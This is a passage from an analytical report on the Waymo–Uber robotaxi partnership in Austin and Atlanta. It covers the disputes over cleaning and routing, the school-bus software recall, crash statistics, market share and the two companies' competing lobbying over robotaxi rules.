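The most useful data would show what a car earns per available hour on each app, after commission and depot costs, for every hour of the week. If cars on Waymo's app earned about as much as those on Uber at all hours, Waymo would have little need for Uber. If they earned less only in the quiet hours, Waymo would do best to use both apps. If they were short of riders even on ordinary evenings, Waymo might be better off selling rides only through Uber again.

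Waymo would also need to know how many people its app turned away at peak hours and whether they came back, which it can track itself. But only Uber will know how many of its customers requested a ride near an idle Waymo and got a human driver.

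## Who answers for routing, cleanliness and safety

Waymo and Uber also disagree about ride quality. Uber handles dispatch and cleaning in Austin and Atlanta, and Waymo handles the driving, so each company can plausibly blame the other for a bad trip.

### What each company complained about

The Financial Times reported complaints from both companies in July 2026, citing unnamed sources. According to Just Auto's account of that report, Waymo was unhappy with how clean the cars were and how Uber routed them, while Uber objected to the financial terms, the limited deployment and Waymo's cars becoming unavailable in bad weather. Bloomberg reported that Uber was also frustrated by persistent safety problems and felt that Waymo had not been forthcoming about incidents, according to The Next Web.

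"Limited deployment" could mean too few cars, too small a service area or too many excluded trips, such as those to the airports. Waymo had by then supplied the "hundreds" of cars the companies announced in 2024, so Uber presumably wanted more than it had been promised in public.

These complaints came out as the companies were deciding whether to renew their contract, when each had a reason to make the other look like the worse partner. Outsiders can check the safety complaints against documents that regulators publish, but they can check very little about cleaning.

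Dirty cars are a problem for robotaxis in general. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* (King, 2026) describes how some passengers, with no driver to deter them, leave vomit and feces on the seats. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, published by a San Francisco Bay Area news site, Reist (2026) interviewed a Waymo depot worker about the job. To show that Uber is at fault, Waymo would need evidence that cars in Austin and Atlanta are dirtier than its cars elsewhere, and it has published none.

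The robotaxis on Uber may well be dirtier, because they probably make more trips. A car that makes 30 trips a day gets dirty sooner than one that makes 18, and it spends less time at the depot. Waymo's complaint about cleaning could therefore stem partly from the high utilisation that Uber offered it.

### The cul-de-sacs in Atlanta

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, told the local station WSB-TV that empty Waymos kept driving into it, usually early in the morning. One neighbour counted about 50 between six and seven o'clock one day. Residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, and groups had appeared in recent weeks, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026).

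Later accounts differ on how bad it was. Just Auto wrote that dozens of cars "blocked" a cul-de-sac, while The Next Web reported that they circled it. The neighbour's count of 50 may include repeat visits by the same cars, since the whole fleet in Austin and Atlanta was only about 400.

Waymo blamed Uber's routing, and the Financial Times' sources also said Uber was responsible for routing the cars. Uber probably did send them to that part of the city, but the Waymo Driver normally chooses the streets. One resident said the same thing was happening in "almost every little cul-de-sac in our area". If Uber had sent the cars to one badly chosen point, they should have gathered on one street. Because they turned up in several dead ends, it seems more likely that they had been directed to stay in the neighbourhood and were using those streets to wait or turn round.

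That is a guess based on a couple of quotations. The companies could settle the matter by comparing the destinations Uber sent with the routes the cars planned, but neither has published these records. The residents wanted "the Waymos" to stop, and Waymo got most of the public blame for an incident that Uber may have caused.

### The school buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymos in both Austin and Atlanta began driving past buses showing these signals.

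The first case to become widely known happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus, then steered around its front and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. A news report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

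In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

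Waymo installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was a formal notice of the defect and its remedy and didn't require anyone to bring a car in. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and said no collisions had resulted.

In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin school district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". It described a Waymo passing a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Austin's schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's reported six.

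A different kind of failure occurred after the correction. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The board investigates accidents and recommends changes.

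Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo did. This shows how often people break this law, though it doesn't excuse the Waymo. The car stopped and asked for help, and a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Waymo could train its assistants better or program the car to stay stopped whenever it detects a stop arm, but the November correction did neither.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, this time into whether the correction was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted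 Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

The share of incidents after the update may be less bad than "most" suggests, because the period after it was much longer. The update was finished about two months after the faulty software's wide release, and roughly nine months of term time then passed before the new inquiry. If the later incidents were spread evenly over those nine months, their monthly number could have fallen by three quarters and slightly more than half of all incidents would still have come after the update.

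But if they stopped in March, as the citations did, the later incidents all fell within about four months, and the monthly number over that period was still more than half of what it had been before the update. Either way, the update didn't end the problem. Both estimates ignore the growth of Waymo's fleet.

### What Uber knew

Uber contacted Waymo about the Austin incidents in December 2025, according to Just Auto. Uber said it had learned of them from the media, not from Waymo, The Next Web reported. Waymo's monitoring had already picked up a case of the behaviour on 22 September, and its engineers had found the cause in October.

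If Uber's account is right, this is its most serious complaint. Uber was offering its customers rides in these cars. Had it known about the fault, it could have told them or kept the cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day. It isn't public whether the contract required Waymo to tell Uber about such incidents. Uber could also have asked sooner, since NHTSA had announced its investigation in October.

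Uber may even have had a small part in the January case. The car was empty, so it was probably on its way to a rider or a waiting place that Uber had chosen. That would explain why it was on East Oltorf Street, but not why it passed the bus. Federal authorities have looked to Waymo, not Uber, for answers. Waymo filed the recall as the maker of the driving system and owner of the cars, and the NTSB named only Waymo and the school district as parties to its investigation.

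### Floods and freeways

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026, and neither had anything to do with school buses.

| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on after stopping or slowing for a school bus | Updated the software in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Kept cars away from such roads when flooding was likely; final remedy still in development at filing |
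| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed | Restricted freeway driving; final remedy still in development in June |

The flooding recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo imposed the new restrictions the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but its cars still got stuck in floods in Atlanta in May.

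Uber complained that Waymos drove into floodwater and that they became unavailable in bad weather. Waymo's temporary remedy for the flooding problem is to keep cars off certain roads when it rains hard, which makes the availability problem worse. Uber can fairly object to both problems because a better driving system would fix both, but until Waymo has one, making the cars safer in storms will leave fewer of them available.

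The June recall of nearly 3,900 vehicles matters less in Austin and Atlanta, where most rides use surface streets. NHTSA recorded in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. The restriction must have been partial or temporary, because Waymo was still giving driverless freeway rides in November, when it stopped them in every city.

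### How often Waymos crash

The recalls show particular faults, but not how the cars compare with human drivers overall. Waymo's own comparison, the newest available, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and gives separate figures for Austin and Atlanta.

| | All five areas | Austin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 21.1 million | 8.6 million |
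| Crashes with any injury, per million miles: Waymo / human drivers | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.81 / 6.44 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed, per million miles: Waymo / human drivers | 0.29 / 1.61 | 0.24 / 2.32 | 0.23 / 2.77 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death, per million miles: Waymo / human drivers | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.22 |

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records of passenger-vehicle crashes, excluding those on freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano said the company concentrates on injuries because people leave so many minor crashes unreported (Turnbull, 2026, *Waymo makes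 case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*).

In Austin, the rates work out to about 11 injury crashes for Waymo and about 68 for human drivers over the same distance. In Atlanta, they work out to about seven for Waymo and 56 for human drivers. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The absence of serious-injury crashes is weaker evidence. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over Waymo's distance in Atlanta, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

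The size of the advantage depends a good deal on Waymo's adjustments. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an outside check in *Rise of the machines*, a study of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. They read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

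They put the rate of injury crashes for human drivers in Austin at 1.42 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. They used a wider area and made no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate in Austin, 0.52, is still about 63% lower than their figure. The comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage there doesn't depend on its choice of benchmark.

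Waymo did less well in the IIHS study's Austin results, where its overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That figure is based on only two crashes over little more than half a million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been about 48% lower than the human rate. All of those miles date from 2024, before Uber carried anyone in a Waymo there, and the study didn't cover Atlanta.

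About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. The human figures, which include drunk and distracted drivers, are a fair standard for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer. But someone choosing between a Waymo and an UberX would want a comparison with Uber's drivers, who may be safer than average. Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

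Neither study counts a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so Waymo can have a very good crash record and still have a problem with school buses. Children near a stopped bus are often about to cross the road, and a software fault can cause the same mistake in thousands of cars.

The crash figures also offer some evidence that the cars crash about as often whether Uber or Waymo dispatches them. In the three areas where riders mostly or only use Waymo's own app, the injury rate runs from 0.56 to 0.86 per million miles. Austin's rate is slightly below that range and Atlanta's is within it.

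### Uber's public criticism

Uber's executives have publicly criticised Waymo's driving while the company continues to sell rides in Waymo's cars. In April 2026, Praveen Neppalli, Uber's chief technology officer, posted a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo appeared to overtake a city bus in the wrong lane and squeeze between the bus and his car. He called the encounter "scary" and wrote, "Big fan of AVs, but perception ≠ judgment", according to Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives*.

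Neppalli's distinction is useful. It describes the original school-bus fault quite well, since the cars detected the bus, stopped for it and then made a bad decision. But one video can't show how often Waymos make such mistakes, and Uber competes with Waymo for riders in San Francisco.

Khosrowshahi's comments have been more general. In February he said autonomous vehicles had "enormous potential" but were "far from capable of meeting the level of reliability" that customers expect, Electrek reported. According to Yildirim, he told analysts in August that robotaxis had been "incredible" in Uber's markets but had also "had their fair share of issues", and argued for introducing them more slowly than the AI industry has built data centres. He didn't name Waymo in either remark, though it supplied most of the driverless cars on Uber's app.

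Electrek quotes no reply from Waymo to either executive, and Waymo's statement to the Financial Times in July didn't address Uber's complaints. The company usually answers doubts about its safety with its crash data. That data is a strong reply to a general charge that its cars are dangerous, but it doesn't show whether Waymo kept incidents from a partner.

Uber has kept Waymo's cars on its app through the investigations, which suggests that it doesn't consider them too dangerous to use. It also has a commercial reason to stress reliability, because a network with human drivers looks more valuable when robotaxis often fail.

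### What a separate app would change

From January 2028, Waymo will set the fares, dispatch the cars and handle support for rides booked through its own app. If empty cars fill a cul-de-sac again, Waymo won't be able to blame another company. It will have records of where it sent the cars and how they got there, so it will be able to find the cause itself.

Waymo's plan will not change how the Waymo Driver behaves at a school bus, because Waymo writes the software and the cars run it whichever app the rider used. The faulty release affected Waymo's driverless cars in general, not just those on Uber. Many of the known cases come from Austin and Atlanta, but that may be because people there were recording them. The bus in the January case had cameras made to catch vehicles that pass it, and Waymos may have passed other buses where nobody was filming.

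The new app will, however, remove Uber from those rides, and Uber could in principle press Waymo for answers or stop sending the cars until it got them. But Uber wasn't much of a safeguard, since it says it heard about the school buses from the news. The school district's cameras and the federal investigators did more, and both will still be there in 2028.

Cleaning may improve, but owning the app won't be enough by itself. If Waymo hires a depot contractor in Austin and Atlanta, as it has in Miami and Dallas, another company's workers will still clean the cars, but Waymo would choose that company, set the standard and be able to replace it. Now it has to complain to Uber about a contractor that Uber hired. The cars that stay on Uber until May 2028 will presumably keep using AVOMO's depots.

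## Whether each company can replace what the other supplied

If Waymo leaves Uber altogether in May 2028, Waymo will need someone to charge and clean the cars that AVOMO looks after now, and Uber will lose all its current driverless cars in the two cities. Waymo will need its own riders sooner, from January. The companies have separated once before, in Phoenix, but on such a small scale that neither had much to replace.

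### The end of the Phoenix pilot

Phoenix was the only city where riders could get a Waymo through both Waymo's app and Uber's. Waymo rides through Uber began there in October 2023 and stopped in May 2026. The Next Web reported that the companies confirmed the end only on 29 June, after riders noticed that the cars had disappeared from the Uber app. That delay is probably why some accounts say the rides ended in June.

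Uber told TechCrunch that the Phoenix contract had reached its end date, and neither company described a falling-out. Uber called Phoenix "an intentionally limited deployment" of just over a dozen dedicated cars, and said the experience had helped it build up faster in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo called the pilot productive and moved the cars back into its own Phoenix fleet, according to Quartz.

Waymo also said the cars had made "hundreds of thousands of trips" with Uber. If 13 cars worked for the full 31 months, 200,000 trips would be about 16 per car per day, and 300,000 about 25. So Uber seems to have kept them reasonably busy in a city where people could also call a Waymo directly. However, *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City* (Kenney, 2026) notes that the 2023 deal also covered deliveries, so the count may include them.

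The Phoenix separation is weak evidence of how well either company would replace the other in Austin and Atlanta. Uber had about a dozen cars in Phoenix, roughly 3% of the 400 or so that Waymo had there in August 2025. Waymo already had its own depots and an app that people there used, so it could absorb a dozen more cars without finding many new riders. Uber lost too few cars for most of its customers to notice. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo has no app open to the public, Uber controls the depots, and about 400 cars are involved.

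Uber said in June that it was preparing a partnership in Phoenix with another robotaxi company, which doesn't seem to have been named yet. That launch should be more informative than the pilot was, because the newcomer's cars will compete with several hundred Waymos from the first day.

### How much of the market Waymo has won with its own app

California, where the two companies compete, offers better evidence on whether Waymo can find riders without Uber.

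Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there so far, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 a day. The rough estimates for mid-2025 put San Francisco and Los Angeles together at about 23,000 a day, so Waymo has probably more than doubled its rides in California in a little over a year. Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger.

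Estimates of its market share vary a great deal:

| Date | Area | What the estimate covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Waymo's San Francisco zone | Rides that start and end in the zone | 22% |
| April 2025 | Waymo's San Francisco zone | Customers' spending on rides | 27% |
| 2026 | San Francisco | Waymo's share of the market, against 55% for Uber | About 25% |
| Published in August 2026 | San Francisco and Los Angeles | Value of robotaxi orders | 15% in each |
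| Published in August 2026 | Phoenix | Value of robotaxi orders | 16% |

The 22% comes from Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025) and excludes airport trips. The 27% is an estimate by the research firm YipitData, reported in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). YipitData's series uses receipts from more than a million US email accounts and covers only Waymo's operating zone, according to the method published by the investment firm BOND. The 25% is from Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*.

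The newest figures also come from YipitData. They appear in Darth Sahara (2026), *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* ("Waymo took up to 19% of the taxi market in large US cities"), on the Russian technology site iXBT. They cover robotaxis in general, but in California that means Waymo, which provided all of the state's paid robotaxi rides, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

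The table's newer estimate for San Francisco, 15%, probably covers a larger area than the earlier 27%, including suburbs and airport trips that Waymo serves less. Waymo's rides in California doubled, so its share could have fallen that far only if the whole market had grown several times over. For a city as a whole, 15% is probably the better guide, because the higher numbers describe the places where Waymo concentrates its cars.

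Waymo has attracted many riders in San Francisco without Uber, going from almost nothing in August 2023 to a 22% share of its zone there sixteen months later. At that pace, an app that opened in Austin in January 2028 would reach a similar share in the spring of 2029, a year after the contract with Uber expires.

Waymo could move faster this time, because people in Austin and Atlanta already know its cars and it now has far more of them. But San Francisco is an unusually favourable market. Sacra describes Waymo as using small fleets there to "skim" the densest and busiest periods of demand, with a contribution margin (the share of each fare left after the costs that rise with every trip) of about 63%. Austin and Atlanta are more spread out, so they may offer Waymo less of this very profitable demand.

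### Whether Waymo takes riders from Uber

According to Donnelly's figures, Uber's share of the market in Waymo's San Francisco zone fell from 66% to 55% between August 2023 and the end of 2024, a loss of a sixth. Lyft's share fell from 34% to 22%, a loss of about a third. If the market in the zone grew by 20% over those sixteen months, Uber did as much business there at the end as at the start.

Uber's statements suggest that it has kept growing in Los Angeles and San Francisco. In August 2026 Krishnamurthy told analysts that Uber's trip growth in the two cities had "meaningfully outpaced the rest of the country" in the second quarter. He gave no percentages, and Uber's reinvested insurance savings may explain much of the growth.

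Khosrowshahi said Uber's "category position" had improved over the year, but he didn't define the term. His claim is harder to reconcile with Waymo's growth. Uber could have gained on Lyft while Waymo gained on both, or Uber may leave robotaxis out of the category.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) tracks individual established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 people who first used Waymo's app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

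| | People who took up Waymo | People who never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All rides per person, January to June 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| All rides per person, January to June 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| Change in Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |

Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, while the people who started using Waymo took more trips overall. On its face, this suggests that Waymo added rides and took hardly any from Uber.

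The comparison can't establish that, because people chose whether to try Waymo. Those who did had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the others in early 2025. Some may have sold a car or started a new job, and would have taken more Uber trips in 2026 if Waymo hadn't been available. In that case Waymo did take rides from Uber, even though Uber trips fell equally in both groups. The sample is also small, at 268 people.

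The drop in both groups is consistent with Uber's claim to be growing. Any group of established customers shrinks a little as people move away or change their habits, and this kind of study leaves out the new customers who replace them.

Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* reports, based on card payments, that Uber users spent $174 on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride, 7.5% less than before. But riders in YipitData's data who never tried Waymo cut their Uber trips by more than 7.5%, so the drop in spending could have happened anyway.

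In Earnest Analytics' data, over 33% of Waymo's customers came back 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. People who rode with Waymo that early were probably enthusiasts, so later customers may be less loyal.

Waymo probably takes some rides from Uber and Lyft and adds others. Tidmarsh reported that drivers in Los Angeles were working and earning less, which fits with Waymo taking rides, while Uber's continued growth fits with Waymo adding them. So far Waymo has won a sizeable share without shrinking Uber's business in these cities, which means that Waymo can manage there without Uber's customers and Uber without Waymo's cars. That may change once Waymo has enough cars to serve a whole city at peak times.

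### Who else could put robotaxis on Uber

In Austin and Atlanta, Uber could replace Waymo's rides much more easily than its cars. About 400 Waymos making 30 trips a day, near the top of the range Khosrowshahi gave for Uber's partners, would provide 12,000 trips. About 800 of Uber's drivers could provide the same number at 15 trips a day each, the old California average. That is a manageable number of drivers across two large cities, though Uber would have to attract them at the right hours.

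Replacing Waymo's cars would strain Uber. Even if Uber meets its target of 2,000 driverless cars by 2027, and 400 of them are Waymos, replacing those 400 would take a quarter of the 1,600 cars from its other suppliers.

Several other companies have a presence in one of the two cities, or have wanted one. Tesla is the most established of them in Austin, where it opened a small, supervised service in June 2025. By April 2026 it had added Houston and Dallas, with some rides monitored and others not, according to Sacra. But Tesla is an unlikely supplier for Uber because, like Waymo, it has its own cars, software and app, and supplying Uber would give a competitor the contact with riders that Waymo now wants back.

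Road to Autonomy reports that May Mobility has launched a commercial robotaxi service in Atlanta. May Mobility works with Lyft there, so a move to Uber would depend partly on what it has promised Lyft.

Zoox looks like Uber's best prospect to replace Waymo in Atlanta. Liedtka reported in June 2025 that Zoox was aiming for the city but had set no date. Since then, Zoox has joined Uber in Las Vegas on terms the two companies could reuse, and Uber wouldn't have to buy Zoox's cars.

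In Austin, Uber might replace Waymo with Nuro, which is preparing to carry Uber's riders in the Bay Area, or with Avride, which The Next Web lists among Uber's partners. According to Road to Autonomy, Avride has no California permit for driverless tests or passenger service, which gives it a reason to look to other states first.

Uber hasn't publicly committed any of them to either city. On the August call, Khosrowshahi listed launches as far ahead as 2028 but named no new supplier for Austin or Atlanta. He named only Los Angeles and San Francisco among Nvidia's planned 28 cities, so the rest could include one or both. He had good reason not to be specific while Uber's exclusive terms with Waymo were in force.

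If a newcomer needed more than a year to go from supervised tests to public rides, as Nuro has in the Bay Area, it would have to be testing in Austin by about the end of 2026 to carry Uber's riders in January 2028. It isn't clear whether Uber's agreement with Waymo prevents Uber from helping with such tests or only from selling the rides.

Uber will probably have one new supplier in each city by mid-2028, with dozens of cars. It could then keep offering driverless rides if Waymo left, but its customers would be less likely to get one, and some of the cars might still carry a safety operator.

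### What Waymo has to build

Waymo's hardest job may be finding local riders, because it will have to persuade Uber's users to open a second app. More than half of eligible consumers in Uber's dense US markets have used Uber in the past 12 months, Krishnamurthy said in August. Uber also knows their habits well enough that three-quarters of its rides begin with the rider choosing a destination the app suggested.

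YipitData's figures give a rough idea of how many it needs. People who started using Waymo took about 16 Uber trips each in the first half of 2026, and about nine with Lyft and Waymo combined. If they used Lyft as much as before, about five of those nine were with Waymo.

Suppose Waymo opens its app with 200 cars across the two cities and wants each car to make 20 trips a day. It would need to sell about 725,000 rides in six months. At five rides per person, that means about 145,000 active customers. The number could be much lower, because long-standing users probably ride more often than people in their first year. Visitors who already have the app will also help. But Waymo would still need enough customers within months of opening, or it would have to accept fewer trips per car.

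Waymo will also need workers and places to clean, charge and repair those cars. AVOMO has about one worker for every two cars in Austin and Atlanta, so 200 more cars would require about 100 more workers at the same ratio. Each city needs its own depot with enough power to charge many cars at once, and the power supply can take longer to arrange than the building.

Waymo ran its own driverless cars in Austin before Uber took over the depots, so it has some experience to build on. It could also hire a contractor, as it has in other cities.

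AVOMO would be the obvious choice because its workers already know Waymo's cars and its depots are already running. Whether it could work for Waymo directly depends on its contract with Uber, which isn't public. Waymo could also pay Uber to keep running the depots for both apps, much as Lyft's subsidiary does in Nashville. That would avoid the cost of a second set of depots, but Waymo has reportedly been unhappy with how clean the cars are under the current arrangement.

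Waymo's notice to Uber is the clearest sign of preparation. Uber's public description of the notice covers the app and the launch date, but not the depots, chargers or contractor that Waymo will use. Waymo still has time to arrange these. It announced its Nashville service with Lyft in 2025, and by September 2026 its cars there were taking requests from both apps. On that schedule, Waymo could choose a contractor for Austin and Atlanta in early 2027 and still launch in January 2028.

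Waymo could be delayed, because it has been opening cities more slowly than it planned. The Next Web reported in June that Waymo was launching in around 20 new cities in 2026, but in November it was serving 14 in total, including several that had opened in earlier years. Waymo may have planned only to start testing in some of the 20, but Austin and Atlanta will still have to compete with many other cities for its cars and staff.

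## What the two companies want the rules to say

Waymo's launch also depends on the law, because a state can decide whether to allow an app with only robotaxis. Waymo wants lawmakers to allow such apps, while Uber wants lawmakers to require a hybrid network, with robotaxis and human drivers on the same app. The companies have argued hardest over this in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., which are still working out their first rules for commercial robotaxis.

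Waymo spent more than $1 million lobbying the federal government between April and June 2026. That was over twice as much as a year earlier and close to Uber's spending, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

### New Jersey and the 85% rule

New Jersey's legislature has been considering a three-year pilot programme for driverless cars. The state's transport department would run it and a nine-member task force would oversee it, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program*.

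In July 2026, WIRED reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated an addition that would, for three years, require human drivers to complete 85% of the rides on any platform that offered driverless ones. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* notes that the requirement could keep standalone robotaxi apps out of the state.

Under such a rule, an app needs almost six human-driven rides for every robotaxi ride. Suppose Waymo opened in New Jersey with 200 cars making 20 trips a day each. Those 4,000 daily trips would be legal only if human drivers made nearly 22,700 trips on the same app. At 15 trips a day per driver, the old California average, that would take about 1,500 drivers, and Waymo's app has none. Waymo would have to recruit them or put its cars on an app like Uber's. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Lobbying to Put Human Drivers in D.C. Waymos* describes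 the same choice for Washington.

Uber and Lyft already have drivers, so they could add robotaxis until these made up 15% of their rides. The rule would shut out Tesla's app as well as Waymo's. A small robotaxi company that planned to sell its rides through Uber anyway would lose little at first, but it could not easily leave Uber later.

The New Jersey rule would limit robotaxis much more than a hybrid network requires. In the earlier worked example, robotaxis on a hybrid network made 960 of the city's 1,200 daily trips. The rule would allow them 180, which four cars could handle. Uber can accept that limit for now because robotaxis make so few of its trips. Statewide, the rule would hold robotaxis to roughly the market share that YipitData estimates they already have in San Francisco.

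The pending bill did not include Uber's language in July. The Senate Transportation Committee adopted the current text, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), on 11 May and sent it to the budget committee the same day. The Assembly's version went to the Assembly appropriations committee on 1 June, and that committee listed it for consideration on 23 June, according to FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026).

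Sensor requirements can also decide which companies may operate. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). Waymo's cars already carry radar and lidar.

### Washington and the permit fees

Waymo, in turn, is accused of favouring high permit fees for new robotaxi operators. The accusation comes from a Financial Times report of July 2026. *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays it without giving a place or an amount. The most likely place is Washington, D.C., where Waymo backed a bill that, when introduced, would have charged each operator $1 million to apply and $5 million for a three-year permit. A ride-hailing company with human drivers pays $5,500 in application fees, according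 to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*.

The evidence that Waymo actively sought high fees is thin. Its support for the bill doesn't show that it wanted every fee in it. Waymo would have had to pay too, and it may have seen $6 million as a tolerable price for entering the city. *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) reports that industry witnesses at a hearing on 13 July mostly supported the bill but objected to its tax on each mile driven, its limit on fleet size and its ban on paid rides until 2028.

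Waymo would still have gained from them. $6 million spread over 200 cars making 20 trips a day for three years is about $1.37 a trip. For a newcomer running ten cars at the same rate, it is about $27 a trip, more than most fares.

The bill also required 180 days and 250,000 miles of local testing. Waymo had already done that, which would have given it a lead of at least six months, according to *Uber阻击Waymo垄断 DC自动驾驶新规掀行业大战* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Tesla and other companies opposed the fees and the testing rule. Uber argued that the bill could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*. That worry was reasonable under the bill's original terms.

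Charles Allen, the council member who wrote the bill, released a much cheaper version in November. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, set out the changes:

| | As introduced | Revised, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Both fees, per car, for a fleet of 200 | $30,000 | $825 |
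| Both fees, per car, for a fleet of 10 | $600,000 | $2,250 |
| Tax per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Largest fleet | 200 cars, which the transport department could raise | 200 cars per operator and 800 in the city, unless the council passed a new law |
| Local testing before applying | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |

The new version would have helped small companies and removed much of Waymo's advantage. Washington allows testing only with a person in the car, so Waymo's existing miles there would probably not have counted as driverless. A fixed limit of 200 cars would also have hurt Waymo most, since it has the most cars to deploy.

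Uber asked for a hybrid rule instead. Rogers, of the think tank Innovation Majority Institute, called this an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve a company rather than the public (The Next Web, *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, 2026). He has a point, because Uber's rule would have reduced the danger of a Waymo monopoly by making every robotaxi company depend on one of the few apps with enough drivers.

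A council committee voted the bill down on 12 November, so neither company got its way (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The result suits Uber better, because its human drivers still face no competition from commercial robotaxis in the city.

### The reasons each company gives

Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) makes the public case for a hybrid network of human drivers and robotaxis. Uber argues that this network gives drivers time to adapt and keeps rides available when robotaxis have to stop in a storm or a blackout. Drivers can also help older and disabled people into the car. Uber expects about 8,000 of the US cities it serves to have no robotaxis for the foreseeable future, and warns that elsewhere robotaxi service will favour rich neighbourhoods.

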